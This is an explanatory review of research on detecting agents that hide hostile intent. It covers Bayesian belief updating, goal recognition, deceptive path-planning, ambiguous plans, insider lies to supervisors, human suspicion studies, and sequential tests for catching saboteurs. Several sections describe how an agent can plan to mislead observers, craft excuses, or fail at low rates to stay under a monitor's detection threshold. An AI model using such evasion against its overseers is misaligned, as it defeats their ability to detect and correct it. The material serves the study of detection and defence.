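# Detecting and modelling agents that hide hostile intentions

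## The problem of hidden hostile intent

People, companies and computer programs have to infer the intentions of those they deal with, usually from incomplete evidence. This is hardest when the other party is hostile and hides it. Researchers in artificial intelligence, game theory, statistics and military planning study this problem.

A seller on an online marketplace might list cheap goods, such as phone cases, ship them promptly and collect a few hundred good ratings. He then lists several laptops that he never intends to send. Buyers trust his ratings and pay, and by the time the first complaints appear, he has gone with the money. *Responding to Sneaky Agents in Multi-agent Domains* (Seymour and Peterson, 2009) describes this swindle as an occasional pitfall of eBay's rating system and uses it to introduce the sneaky agent, which cooperates when the stakes are low and betrays when they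 are high. An agent here is any person or program that makes choices. The observer, in this case the buyer, is the agent that tries to work out another agent's intent.

The example is awkward because the phone cases did arrive and the ratings were true. A buyer could read the record with perfect care, understand it correctly and still lose her money, because it contained nothing about laptops.

### What the observer cannot see

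The buyer is missing several kinds of information. She does not know the state of the world, including whether the laptops exist. She does not see the seller's actions, so if a parcel never arrives, she cannot tell whether he failed to post it or the carrier lost it. She also does not know his goals or what he has observed. His observations matter because a seller who ships a laptop with a dead battery has cheated her if he tested it, but has made an honest mistake if he did not.

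*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of methods for predicting what other agents will do, contrasts chess, where both players see the whole board and every move, with poker, where nobody sees the other players' cards. Robot soccer is harder still, because a robot has to infer a pass from changes in the ball's position and speed. A partial observation is incomplete or noisy evidence about the world or about what another agent did. Prediction is harder with such evidence, and harder again because the other agent is also acting on private observations, which the observer has to allow for. At the time of the survey, few researchers had tried to learn another agent's behaviour from partial observations, and most of those had worked on games such as poker.

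### Types, beliefs and the arithmetic of suspicion

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) gave game theorists a way to model players who do not know whom they are dealing with. If two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, each firm's price depends on what it expects the other's costs to be, then on what it expects the other to expect about its own costs, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery before play begins. The lottery determines each player's type by drawing its costs and resources, which fix what it stands to gain, and how much it knows about its rival. Each player sees its own draw but not the other's, and both know the odds. This turns uncertainty about the rules of the game into uncertainty about a chance event that has already happened, which game theorists had long experience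 analysing.

In the marketplace, the lottery is the mix of sellers. An agent's type is the set of hidden facts that determine how it behaves, above all its goals and beliefs. Albrecht and Stone instead define a type as a complete rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history so far. Given an assumption about how agents choose actions based on their goals and beliefs, a type in the first sense determines a type in the second.

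A belief is a probability distribution over the things an agent cannot see. The observer begins with a belief about the other agent's type and revises it by Bayes' rule. With two types, and e standing for the new evidence, the rule is simplest as a statement about odds:

P(hostile | e) / P(honest | e) = P(hostile) / P(honest) × P(e | hostile) / P(e | honest)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the agent is hostile than if it is honest.

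To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose one seller in a hundred is sneaky, so the odds start at 1 to 99. Honest sellers fail to deliver 3 per cent of orders, whatever the price. Sneaky sellers fail to deliver 3 per cent of phone cases but 90 per cent of laptops. One missing laptop then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.03, or 30, and the odds move to 30 to 99, a probability of about 23 per cent. The buyer should worry, though the seller is still probably honest. A delivered phone case has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so even two hundred of them leave the odds at 1 to 99.

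The result of this calculation is only as good as the types it assumes. A second buyer might think that crooks cheat on half of their sales, regardless of price. Each delivered phone case then multiplies her odds that the seller is a crook by 0.50/0.97, and after ten deliveries those odds are about 1 to 75,000. When her laptop fails to arrive, they rise to about 1 to 4,500. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but after losing the price of a laptop she is still far surer of the seller than she was before she looked at his record.

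Albrecht and Stone treat this as a general weakness of the method. A belief only compares the types listed in advance, so all the probability can end up on a type that is almost arbitrarily wrong, provided that type never gave probability zero to anything that happened. They point to statistical tests that can reject a model outright, after which the observer may fall back on a cautious default.

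### Acting on a belief

A buyer also has to do something, and what she does affects what she will learn. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP: one agent choosing actions without seeing the full state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from six parts:

- a set S of states of the world and a set A of actions;
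- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a);
- a set Ω of observations, and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o once action a has led to s′.

The agent keeps a belief b over the states. After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

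The sum uses the old belief to calculate how probable each state is after the action. The factor O then gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Their small example has four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. A robot starts on one of the other three with equal probability. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. If it had started on the second square, it would probably have reached the goal, so its belief about where it is shifts to 10 per cent for the first square and 45 per cent each for the second and fourth. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability of the fourth square rises to nearly 74 per cent. Not seeing the goal is therefore evidence of the robot's location, but because moves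 can fail, the probability of every square except the goal stays above zero.

A POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. A small test order can do both, though in the case above the buyer would learn nothing from it, because the sneaky seller fills small orders as reliably as anyone. Once the seller's type is part of the hidden state, a POMDP can describe dealing with a stranger, at least in outline. The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, also includes models of the other agent, including that agent's beliefs.

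### Hostile, faulty, random or self-interested

A missing laptop has explanations other than fraud. Seymour and Peterson give three reasons why a program that used to cooperate may turn on its partners: it was sneaky all along, a hacker has altered it, or a random bit flip has made it behave erratically. There are a few more possible explanations when the seller is human.

A hostile agent plans to harm the observer because it cannot reach its goal otherwise. A faulty agent has the right goal but fails to carry it out, as when a seller's label printer drops a line of the buyer's address. A random agent's choices follow no goal. A merely self-interested agent may harm the observer, but its goal does not depend on harming her. For example, a seller who gets a better offer for a laptop takes it and leaves the first buyer without one, but he would have sold to both buyers if he had two laptops.

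The fraudster is close to that last case. He wants money rather than to make people suffer, and Seymour and Peterson themselves call the sneaky agent's betrayals selfish and greedy. But he still counts as hostile, because his scheme works only if people pay and get nothing.

All of this looks the same to the buyer. No single act is unique to one type, but the types differ in how likely the act is and what that likelihood depends on. A broken printer causes phone cases and laptops to go missing at the same rate. The self-interested seller fails to deliver when he gets a better offer, and stops doing so if the marketplace fines him enough. The sneaky seller fails more often when the sale is worth more, but detecting that pattern requires watching several expensive sales, and he plans to leave after the first batch.

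Erratic behaviour does not show whether an agent is hostile either. Albrecht and Stone note that agents make mistakes and may also randomise deliberately, as a poker player sometimes bluffs so that opponents can't infer his hand from his bets. The hacked program poses a different problem, because its good record is genuine but dates from before the hacker took control.

The cause of a betrayal matters because different causes need different remedies. An escrow account, which holds the payment until the parcel arrives, removes a fraudster's profit but doesn't fix a broken printer. Seymour and Peterson's model lets an agent's trustworthiness change at random, whatever the reason, and they left identifying the cause of a betrayal in a noisy setting to future work.

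### Evidence from someone who knows it will be read

Intent here means a goal that explains an agent's past choices and predicts its next ones. If the seller's goal were one large theft, the cheap sales would make sense as an investment and something like the laptops would be expected next, whereas the laptops would be a surprise if the goal were a steady income from phone cases. The definition doesn't require malice or consciousness, so it applies to programs as well as people. Albrecht and Stone observe that the same action can indicate different intentions depending on whether the agents' goals are shared or in conflict.

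In ordinary prediction, noise follows a fixed rule, which the POMDP represents with the function O. A corridor's appearance does not depend on whether the robot in it is lost. A concealer, however, knows that somebody will read his record, knows roughly how, and chooses what goes into it. If buyers trust anyone with two hundred good ratings, he earns them. If they start to demand a year of trading as well, he waits a year. He picks actions whose likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning that an honest agent would be about as likely to take them, and he can keep this up for as long as it costs him less than he expects to steal.

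Much of the research on inferring goals does not address this difficulty. According to Albrecht and Stone, most methods of plan recognition, which infer an agent's goal and plan from its actions, assume that the agent does not know it is being watched. Researchers call this case keyhole plan recognition. The assumption is reasonable for a tutoring program that follows a student's work, for example, but not for the marketplace.

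### Where the research came from

Military planners could not ignore the problem of hidden hostile intent. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) uses the term "adversarial reasoning" for computational methods of working out an adversary's state, intentions and actions while trying to counter them. The paper describes a programme that began in autumn 2004 as current, so its picture of the field is much older than its date suggests. It divides the work into recognising the opponent's intent and plans, discovering deception, and forming a strategy that allows for countermoves. Discovering deception is necessary because a capable adversary will conceal their plans and plant false signs, so the plan an observer recognises may be the one the adversary wanted them to see.

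The starting point was CADET, a program that expanded a commander's outline of a ground operation into a detailed plan, including enemy reactions and responses to them. Nine army and marine officers graded its plans for five scenarios alongside plans by human staff, without knowing which were which. The program's mean grade was 4.2 out of 10 and the humans' was 4.4, a difference well within the spread of the grades, and the judges never felt that it neglected the enemy. Yet CADET did no look-ahead. It used rules to attach stock reactions to each move, and no part of it dealt with concealment or deception. This suggests that a plan can seem to take proper account of an opponent even if it was made by taking everything he shows at face value.

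With RAID, the 2004 programme, the American defence research agency DARPA tried to fill the gap. Observations in battle are already partial, late and often wrong, and the enemy works continuously to make them worse. One approach Kott and Ownby describe is to be suspicious of the hypotheses that would help the enemy most if the commander accepted them. A buyer using this approach would look hardest at the belief that a good record with phone cases carries over to laptops. Kott and Ownby also warn that when software looks for patterns in enemy movements, an enemy who learns those patterns can use them to deceive the software's owner.

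Another line of research concerned software agents that have to choose whom to work with. It mostly treated trustworthiness as a hidden quantity, the trust rating, which the observer estimates much as eBay's buyers do. Some agents poll their acquaintances for recommendations, and others exchange non-binding statements of what they are about to do. Seymour and Peterson reviewed these methods and criticized them all for basing decisions on the current rating and neglecting the possibility that an agent has been cooperating on small tasks in order to be trusted with a large one.

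## Inferring a goal from actions chosen to hide it

A seller's rating records what he has done but not why. Goal recognition means inferring which of several goals an agent is pursuing from some of its actions, so in principle it could tell a buyer whether two hundred delivered phone cases are part of a business or a swindle. Early programs compared an agent's actions with a library of plans and could recognise only plans that somebody had written down. A 2009 method by Ramírez and Geffner needed no library, but it ruled out every goal for which the agent's actions were even slightly inefficient. Their 2010 paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, assigns each goal a probability instead.

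The observer needs a list of candidate goals, a prior probability for each, and a description of the possible actions and their costs. It also needs a planner, a program that searches for a low-cost sequence of actions leading to a goal.

### Comparing the cost of two plans

For each goal G and sequence of observed actions O, the planner finds the cheapest plan for G that contains O and the cheapest plan for G that does not. The method then subtracts one cost from the other:

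Δ(G, O) = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

A positive difference means that the agent went out of its way, if G was its goal. A negative difference means that it would have had to go out of its way to do anything else. Ramírez and Geffner assume that agents are more likely to follow cheap plans than expensive ones, with the probability falling exponentially as the cost rises. This gives the likelihood:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β Δ(G, O)))

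The constant β sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. When β is near zero, the observations hardly affect the inference, but when it is large, even a small detour almost rules a goal out. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors, as it did for the two types of seller.

The observer need not have seen every action, because a plan counts as containing O if the observed actions occur in it in the right order, with any number of unseen actions in between. To enforce this, the method adds a marker to the planning problem for each observed action, and an action can switch its marker on only if the previous marker is already on. A plan fits the observations exactly when it ends with the last marker on, so an ordinary planner can find both plans that fit and plans that do not, without modification. One drawback is that the method treats a period when nobody was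 watching the same as a period when somebody looked for the agent and did not find it.

It also assumes that actions always work and that both sides know the starting situation. It scores each goal using only the best plans for reaching it. If four plans tie as the best way to reach a goal and only one contains the observed actions, Δ is zero and the computed likelihood is one half, though one quarter would be more accurate.

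Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem by generating a plan for a secret goal and revealing between 10 and 100 per cent of its actions. In one, a hacker attacks a set of servers, with 15 possible goals. Given a tenth of the actions, or about two, the method always placed the true goal among its top candidates, which numbered 1.8 on average. Given half of the actions, it always identified the true goal alone. A puzzle in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words was harder, and a tenth of the actions left an average of six words tied. These are good results, but the hacker in the test followed the most efficient plan to his goal and did not try to look like anyone else.

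### A walk that gives nothing away

Suppose a robot starts at (0,0) on an open grid and moves one square at a time up, down, left or right. It is heading either for a storeroom at (10,4), which it plans to rob, or for a charging point at (10,−4). Both are 14 steps away, and the observer considers both destinations equally likely.

The robot walks along the axis to (10,0). A plan for either goal can include those ten steps and still cost 14, and a plan that avoids them also costs 14. Δ is therefore zero for both goals, both likelihoods are one half, and the observer's belief stays where it began. For 10 of its 14 steps the robot has kept the likelihood ratio at exactly 1, and it has not paid anything to do so. The next step, to (10,1), raises the cost of reaching the charging point to 16, because the robot would have to come back. With β set to 1, the belief then moves quickly:

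| Robot at | Steps left to the storeroom | Δ for the charging point | Probability of the storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,0) | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| (10,1) | 3 | 2 | 81% |
| (10,2) | 2 | 4 | 97% |
| (10,3) | 1 | 6 | 99.5% |

The recogniser works as intended but still identifies the goal late. A guard who needs five steps to reach the storeroom door will be too late even if she sets off when the robot is at (10,1). Sequential tests address questions such as whether she should set off at 81 per cent or wait for another step. Better cameras would not help her much, because an observer who saw the robot only once, at (10,0), would hold the same belief as one who had watched all ten steps.

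Selling phone cases hides the sneaky seller's goal, just as walking along the axis hides the robot's. The seller has one advantage over the robot, because he earns a little money from each case.

### Planning to be misread

Once a recogniser exists, an agent can run it on its own plans. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) does this for movement on a map. In its example, a convoy taking an important person to one of five destinations tries to deceive an observer who wants to send an assassin to the right one, so most readers would side with the deceiver.

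A step is deceptive if, at that point, some other goal looks at least as probable to the observer as the real one. An agent can hide its real goal, which leaves the observer undecided, or suggest a false one, which makes the false goal look more probable than the real one. The last deceptive point is the point on the path after which the real goal remains the most probable until the end.

On a map, they found, the ranking of the goals depends only on where the agent is now. The observer compares the cost from the agent's current position to each goal with the cost from the start to that goal, and how the agent got there makes no difference. Anyone can therefore work out the ranking for every position before the agent moves, and draw around each goal the region in which that goal leads. The distance from a goal to the nearest edge of its region is its radius of maximum probability. A formula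 gives a lower bound for it without computing any probabilities:

radius(g) = min over other goals g′ of [cost(g, g′) + cost(start, g) − cost(start, g′)] / 2

For the storeroom this is (8 + 14 − 14)/2, or 4. Every position less than four steps from the storeroom reveals the robot's goal, whatever path it took. The walk along the axis stays ambiguous up to that limit, so no other route could stay ambiguous any closer to the storeroom.

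The robot could instead show the false by going to (10,−2) first, where the observer gives the charging point a probability of 97 per cent. On its way back up, however, the robot has to pass a point where the observer considers the goals equally likely, and from there on it is as exposed as before. This route takes 18 steps instead of 14. The four extra steps make the observer wrong for a while rather than undecided, which is worthwhile only if she acts on her mistake, for instance by sending the guard to the charging point.

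A defender can use the formula too. A wall along the axis from (1,0) to the far edge of the grid would leave both goals 14 steps from the start but raise the distance between them from 8 to 28. The radius would then be 14, so the robot's first step towards either goal would reveal which one is its target. Network defenders use a related trick, honeypots, which are decoy machines that honest users have no reason to access.

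### Observers who see only part

The robot on the grid was in full view, but the observer in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) gets only sensor readings, and different actions can produce the same reading. She knows the sensors and the candidate goals, and she keeps a set of possible states rather than probabilities. After each reading, she tries every possible action from each state in the set and keeps the results that would have produced that reading.

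The agent can do this calculation too, and search for a plan that achieves its real goal but leaves the observer with a final set in which at least k of the candidate goals might have come true. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a k-ambiguous plan. They demonstrated one with a robot that adds sugar to a cup while hiding the ingredient from a person in the kitchen. The robot distracts her by asking her to stir something, then takes sugar from an unlabelled container. She notices only that it has picked up an ingredient, which might have been salt.

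Keeping the goal ambiguous in this way tends to make plans longer. In one example four blocks stand in a tower, and the sensors show whether the gripper is lifting a block from the table or from another block, but not which block it holds. The agent's real goal is to put block A on block B, which takes six actions. To keep three goals possible, it performs those six actions and then moves other blocks around for six more. In a larger set of block problems, with k set to 5, the ambiguous plans produced 9.3 readings on average, compared with 6.9 for plans meant to be understood. The gap almost disappeared in one of the other two domains. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the additional moves as "time-wasting". An observer who counted readings could notice them, since the agent in the tower example takes twelve actions and none of the three goals needs more than eight.

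The observer also gets her readings only after the plan is finished, which suits a robot protecting a recipe better than a guard trying to prevent a theft. The ambiguity holds only if she does not know how the agent computes its plans, although Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that adding random noise to the search would solve this problem.

Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, use a probabilistic model in which the observer also learns from not seeing the agent. The agent knows the full state and what the observer has seen. It assumes that she expects a roughly efficient agent and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and it chooses its moves partly for their effect on that belief. In a small maze, the agent avoids a visible cell on the direct route to the middle goal. The observer would have expected to see it there if it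 were heading for the middle goal, so when she doesn't, she considers that goal less likely.

In the main experiment, the agent crosses an open space with three possible goals and tries to help an observer, who sees only one row of cells, guess the right one. Its score combines penalties for its moves and for the gap between her belief and the truth, so a score closer to zero is better. Over 1,000 simulated runs with the goal on the left, the observer-aware agent scored −3.59, an agent that took the shortest path scored −4.12, and the slightly erratic agent that the observer assumed she was watching scored −6.76. The observer-aware agent went to the leftmost visible cell and returned to it several times to make its destination clear before continuing out of sight. In another maze, where the observer noticed only half of its appearances, it took a longer route with more visible cells.

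All of these experiments concern agents that want observers to understand them. Lepers and colleagues explain in an appendix why reversing the reward would not be enough to model a hostile agent. An agent rewarded only for hiding its goal may stay where it is. More seriously, the observer in the model does not know that anyone might be tricking her. Modelling an observer who does know this would require game theory, because the agent's best way to hide its goal and the observer's best way to detect it would depend on each other.

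### Treating odd behaviour as a warning

In 2019, Masters and Sardina proposed a way to deal with deceptive agents, using a recogniser that becomes less confident when the agent looks irrational, meaning that its path so far has been inefficient for every candidate goal.

The 2010 formula does need a correction of this sort. Suppose the robot visits (10,−2), turns back and reaches (10,1). Its whole journey will now take at least 18 steps if it wants the storeroom and 20 if it wants the charging point, so Δ is 4 for the storeroom and 6 for the charging point. The formula gives the storeroom a probability of 88 per cent, compared with 81 per cent when the robot came straight along the axis to the same spot. The observer is therefore surer about the robot that behaved more strangely, which is the weakness Albrecht and Stone described. The two likelihoods are only about 0.018 and 0.002, which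 suggests that neither goal explains the path well, but this information is lost when the likelihoods are normalised.

A simple illustrative correction is to multiply β by the ratio of the lowest possible cost to the lowest cost that fits the observations. Here that ratio is 14/18, which lowers the 88 per cent to 82. The same correction would make the observer less certain about the robot that shuffled blocks. For the robot that walked along the axis, the ratio is 14/14 at every step, so the correction has no effect. Masters and Sardina had themselves pointed out in 2017 that a path can be deceptive without being suboptimal. The correction therefore works on agents that wander, but a concealer whose real goal lies in the same direction as an innocent one has no need to wander. Even when the correction works, it makes the observer less certain, which is often what the concealer wanted.

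A more promising reply is to add the concealer to the list of types. There are 1,001 shortest routes from the start to the charging point, and only one of them follows the axis all the way to (10,0). If honest robots choose among these routes at random, a concealer that always follows the whole axis is 1,001 times as likely to take that route as an honest robot is. Even if only one robot in a hundred is a concealer, the odds are then about ten to one that a robot seen taking it is a concealer. But honest robots may not choose at random. If half of them drive straight along the axis and turn once at the end, a concealer is only twice as likely as an honest robot to take this route, and the probability that the robot is a concealer is only about 2 per cent. The observer therefore needs to know a good deal about how honest robots drive.

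When she does know, the concealer has to take a longer route. Honest robots that choose at random leave the axis after two steps on average, and a concealer who wants to pass for one of them has to turn down towards the charging point as they do. Each step down adds two steps to his journey.

### What people find suspicious

Both replies need a list of goals or types that includes the right one. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues start instead from the observer's uncertainty in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026). They note that goal recognition can flag irrational behaviour but cannot identify the agent's goal. They treat suspicion as a property of the observer, arising when she cannot tell what an agent wants and one of the possibilities is dangerous. The same actions may therefore alarm one person and not another.

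They define three behaviours that should produce it. An obfuscating agent keeps a dangerous goal and a safe one about equally probable. A loitering agent goes straight to the edge of the dangerous goal's radius and moves around there at random before it finishes. A deceptive agent follows the shoe-tying algorithm, named after the film detective who stops to tie his laces while tailing a suspect. It covers half the remaining distance to its real goal, walks purposefully to a random spot, and repeats this until it reaches the goal's radius.

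Thirty people recruited online watched 15 short videos each. The videos showed robots pushing boxes around a warehouse, robots moving about a hospital, or trucks and planes delivering chemicals. The researchers told participants which outcomes were dangerous, such as a robot touching an MRI scanner, and warned them that some of the robots might be malicious. Participants could press "Safe" or "Suspicious", and after pressing "Suspicious" they could also press "Stop". For each button, the table gives averages over the trials in which people pressed it.

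| Behaviour | Flagged as suspicious | Steps before the flag | Distance to nearest dangerous goal at the flag | Actions between flag and stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a safe goal | 23% | 13.6 | 13.8 | 0.7 |
| Straight to a dangerous goal | 92% | 16.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 23.9 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Deception | 88% | 30.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Loitering | 87% | 22.3 | 14.6 | 8.2 |

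Concealment delayed suspicion but seldom prevented it. Deceptive and obfuscating agents got about three steps closer to the dangerous goal than agents that went straight there. The difference was statistically significant, although individual trials varied widely. Participants watched loiterers longest before deciding to stop them. Masters and colleagues suggest that a deceiver could use a loitering decoy to hold a guard's attention while a second agent carries out the hostile task.

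These detection rates probably overstate the participants' ability. Four of the five behaviours ended at a dangerous goal, and the researchers had warned everyone to expect trouble. Participants were 3.8 times as likely to flag a deceptive agent as a safe one. If only one agent in a hundred were hostile, as in the marketplace example, a flagged agent would have about a 4 per cent chance of being hostile. Every safe agent also took the most efficient route, so the results can't show whether people detected hostile intent or merely inefficiency near something dangerous.

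One finding does support the idea that suspicion depends on the observer. Participants in early trials found the chemical deliveries hard to follow. Even after the researchers simplified the instructions, the odds that a participant would flag an honest agent were 46 times higher in that scenario than in the hospital one. The figure is imprecise because there were so few trials, but it suggests that people who do not understand a job are quick to suspect those doing it.

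### An insider with an excuse

An agent that works for somebody can also lie to explain its actions. *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling* (Cates and Sreedharan, 2026) studies an insider who secretly pursues a different goal from the one a supervisor assigned. The supervisor expects the optimal plan for the assigned goal and intervenes if she sees anything else, but intervening takes her κ steps. In the paper's illustration, a robot that should travel diagonally tells her that it cannot move north-east. With that fault, the best route to its assigned goal would be a longer one that passes close to its secret goal. The robot follows this route until it is near enough to reach the secret goal before she can stop it, then goes there.

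A successful attack consists of a set of lies and a plan. The first part of the plan must match the start of an optimal plan for the assigned goal, judged by what the supervisor believes after hearing the lies. The rest must reach the secret goal in at most κ steps. The robot on the grid meets both conditions without telling any lies if its supervisor has sent it to the charging point and needs four steps to stop it.

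Cates and Sreedharan find attacks by merging two planning problems into one. The real robot and the robot the supervisor imagines perform the same actions up to a switch point. After that, the imagined robot continues to the assigned goal, while the real one has κ actions left to reach its own. The search starts with no lies and adds them one at a time, so the first attack it finds uses as few as possible. On six standard planning domains, finding the plan took about a second or less on average, compared with roughly 0.6 seconds for an ordinary plan.

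On grids from 3×3 to 7×7 with random goals, they looked for the smallest κ that allowed an attack. For every grid size, this minimum averaged below 2, and the number of lies per attack averaged at most 0.53. In many cases, then, an honest-looking route already passed close enough to the secret goal. The number of lies rose with the secret goal's distance from the expected path, from an average of 0.17 at one step to 1 at four steps. A supervisor could therefore force an insider to invent more excuses by assigning routes that stay well away from anything sensitive.

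Cates and Sreedharan also asked 42 people to supervise a robot on a simple grid. They told participants that it should take the shortest path and asked them to stop it if it did anything unexpected. The robot took a longer path that brought it within one step of its secret goal. Of the 21 participants who heard no explanation, 16 stopped it in time, compared with 1 of the 21 who heard a lie that accounted for the longer path.

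The difference is far too large to be chance, but it comes from a single scenario. The participants were also poorly placed to spot the deception, because their instructions told them to judge behaviour by whether it followed the shortest path, and the lie changed which path was shortest. In the planning model, the supervisor believes whatever she hears, and the insider knows exactly what she believes about the task. Cates and Sreedharan propose relaxing both assumptions, for example by letting a lie fail with some probability. A supervisor could also check an excuse such as a broken wheel by ordering a test move to the north-east, whereas the robot that walked along the axis made no false claim that she could have tested.

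## How much evidence separates a hostile agent from an honest one

The guard at the storeroom can act on her suspicion now or wait until she is surer. Anyone judging a stranger faces this choice after every observation. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives a rule for making it.

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose that an honest agent fails by accident on 5 per cent of its tasks. A hostile one fails on 20 per cent, because it sabotages some of them. A failure is then four times as probable from a hostile agent as from an honest one, and a success is 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, times as probable. An observer using Bayes' rule multiplies her odds by one of these ratios after each task. Wald's sequential probability ratio test takes logarithms, so that she can add instead:

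Sₙ = Σ ln [P(eᵢ | hostile) / P(eᵢ | honest)]

Evidence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Each failure adds 1.39 nats to the total and each success subtracts 0.17, so about eight successes cancel one failure.

The observer sets two thresholds. If the total reaches the upper one, she declares the agent hostile, and if it reaches the lower one, she declares it honest. Otherwise she keeps watching. The thresholds follow from the error rates she is willing to accept, where α is the probability of accusing an honest agent and β is the probability of clearing a hostile one:

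upper = ln [(1 − β) / α]  lower = ln [β / (1 − α)]

To see why, suppose the upper threshold is A. Any record that ends there is about e^A times as probable from a hostile agent as from an honest one. Hostile agents end there with probability 1 − β and honest ones with probability α, so e^A is roughly (1 − β)/α. The formula is approximate because the total usually jumps slightly past the threshold.

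If both error rates are 1 per cent, the thresholds are 4.6 and −4.6 nats. The observer then needs about 32 tasks on average to reach a decision about a hostile agent and 48 about an honest one. If she fixed the number of tasks in advance, she would need just under 100 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

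### Evidence per observation

How long the test takes depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence per observation when the agent really is hostile:

D(hostile ‖ honest) = Σₑ P(e | hostile) ln [P(e | hostile) / P(e | honest)]

In the example, a hostile agent raises the total by an average of 0.20 × 1.386 − 0.80 × 0.172, or 0.140 nats per task. Because the divergence is not symmetric, an honest agent lowers it by only 0.094 nats per task, so clearing an honest agent takes longer than identifying a hostile one.

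If the observer starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the agent is hostile and wants odds of 99 to 1 before she acts, the odds have to rise by a factor of 9,801, which takes 9.19 nats of evidence. At 0.140 nats per task, that takes about 66 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of about 36.

If the hostile agent fails on only 8 per cent of its tasks, the divergence drops to 0.0081 nats and the observer needs about 1,140 tasks. The agent now causes 3 extra failures per hundred tasks instead of 15, a fifth as many, but detecting it takes 17 times as many tasks. It therefore causes about 34 extra failures before it is caught, compared with 10.

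*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) states that the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If a hostile agent behaves exactly like an honest one until the decisive moment, each observation before then adds ln 1, which is zero, so no number of them can tell the two agents apart. The sneaky seller's phone cases are an example.

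Some hostile agents cannot avoid leaving evidence. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleagues showed that Wald's test could have helped to identify Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered his patients, well before he was caught. Shipman could hide his motive, but each murder added to the number of deaths among his patients.

The figure of 1,140 also depends on the observer knowing to look for a failure rate of 8 per cent. If she built her test for 20 per cent, an agent that fails 8 per cent of the time lowers the total by 0.047 nats per task on average, and she will probably declare it honest. The total falls on average for any failure rate below about 11 per cent, so a saboteur who knows her test settings can fail twice as often as an honest agent and still, on average, move the total towards a verdict of honest.

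### False accusations

When few agents are hostile, many accusations can be false even if the test's error rates are low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are hostile and an observer uses the test with both error rates at 1 per cent. She correctly accuses 99 hostile agents and wrongly accuses 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. Half of her accusations are false, although 99 per cent of her verdicts are correct. If only 10 of the 10,000 were hostile, about 91 per cent of her accusations would be false.

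For 99% of her accusations to be correct with the original mix of agents, she has to raise the upper threshold from 4.6 nats to 9.19. The probability of accusing an honest agent then falls to about 1 in 10,000, so she accuses roughly one honest agent along with the 99 hostile ones. She also needs about twice as many observations of each hostile agent. The threshold matches the earlier figure of 9.19 nats because the starting odds of 1 to 99 come from the proportion of hostile agents in the population.

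How much evidence is needed before accusing an agent depends on what follows the accusation. A marketplace can tolerate half its accusations being wrong if it responds by holding the accused sellers' payments in escrow, but not if it bans them and keeps their money.

### An agent that was honest and then turned

Wald's test assumes that an agent's type never changes, but a hacker could take over a program after it has done 500 honest tasks. The observer would probably have cleared the program after about 50 tasks and stopped watching. If she had kept watching and adding up the evidence, the total would have fallen to about −47 nats by the takeover. It would then take about 336 hostile tasks to bring the total back to zero.

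The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, removes this problem by never letting the total fall below zero:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + ln [P(eₙ | hostile) / P(eₙ | honest)])

The observer raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold b. While the agent is honest, the average step is downwards, but C cannot fall below zero, so it stays near zero apart from brief rises due to chance. After the agent turns hostile, the average step is upwards, and earlier good behaviour does not offset the rise.

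Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, used the procedure to signal when a surgeon's failure rate has changed. They adjusted for risk because a surgeon who takes on sicker patients will lose more of them. An observer needs a similar adjustment when some agents get harder tasks than others.

Raising b makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) reports that the average time to a false alarm grows in proportion to e^b, while the delay after a real change is about b divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) credits Gary Lorden with showing in 1971 that the shortest achievable delay grows at this same rate when false alarms are rare, so little improvement is possible. The table applies these formulas to the saboteur, with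 each CUSUM built for the failure rate it has to detect.

| Average number of honest tasks before a false alarm (at least) | Threshold b, in nats | Delay if the agent now fails 20% of tasks | Delay if it now fails 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 49 tasks | 855 tasks |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 66 tasks | 1,140 tasks |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 82 tasks | 1,425 tasks |

Making false alarms ten times rarer takes only 16 or 17 more tasks with the blatant saboteur, but 285 more with the cautious one. False alarms need to be rarer in large populations. For example, a marketplace with 10,000 honest sellers who each ship one order a day could still get a false alarm almost every day with the threshold in the middle row.

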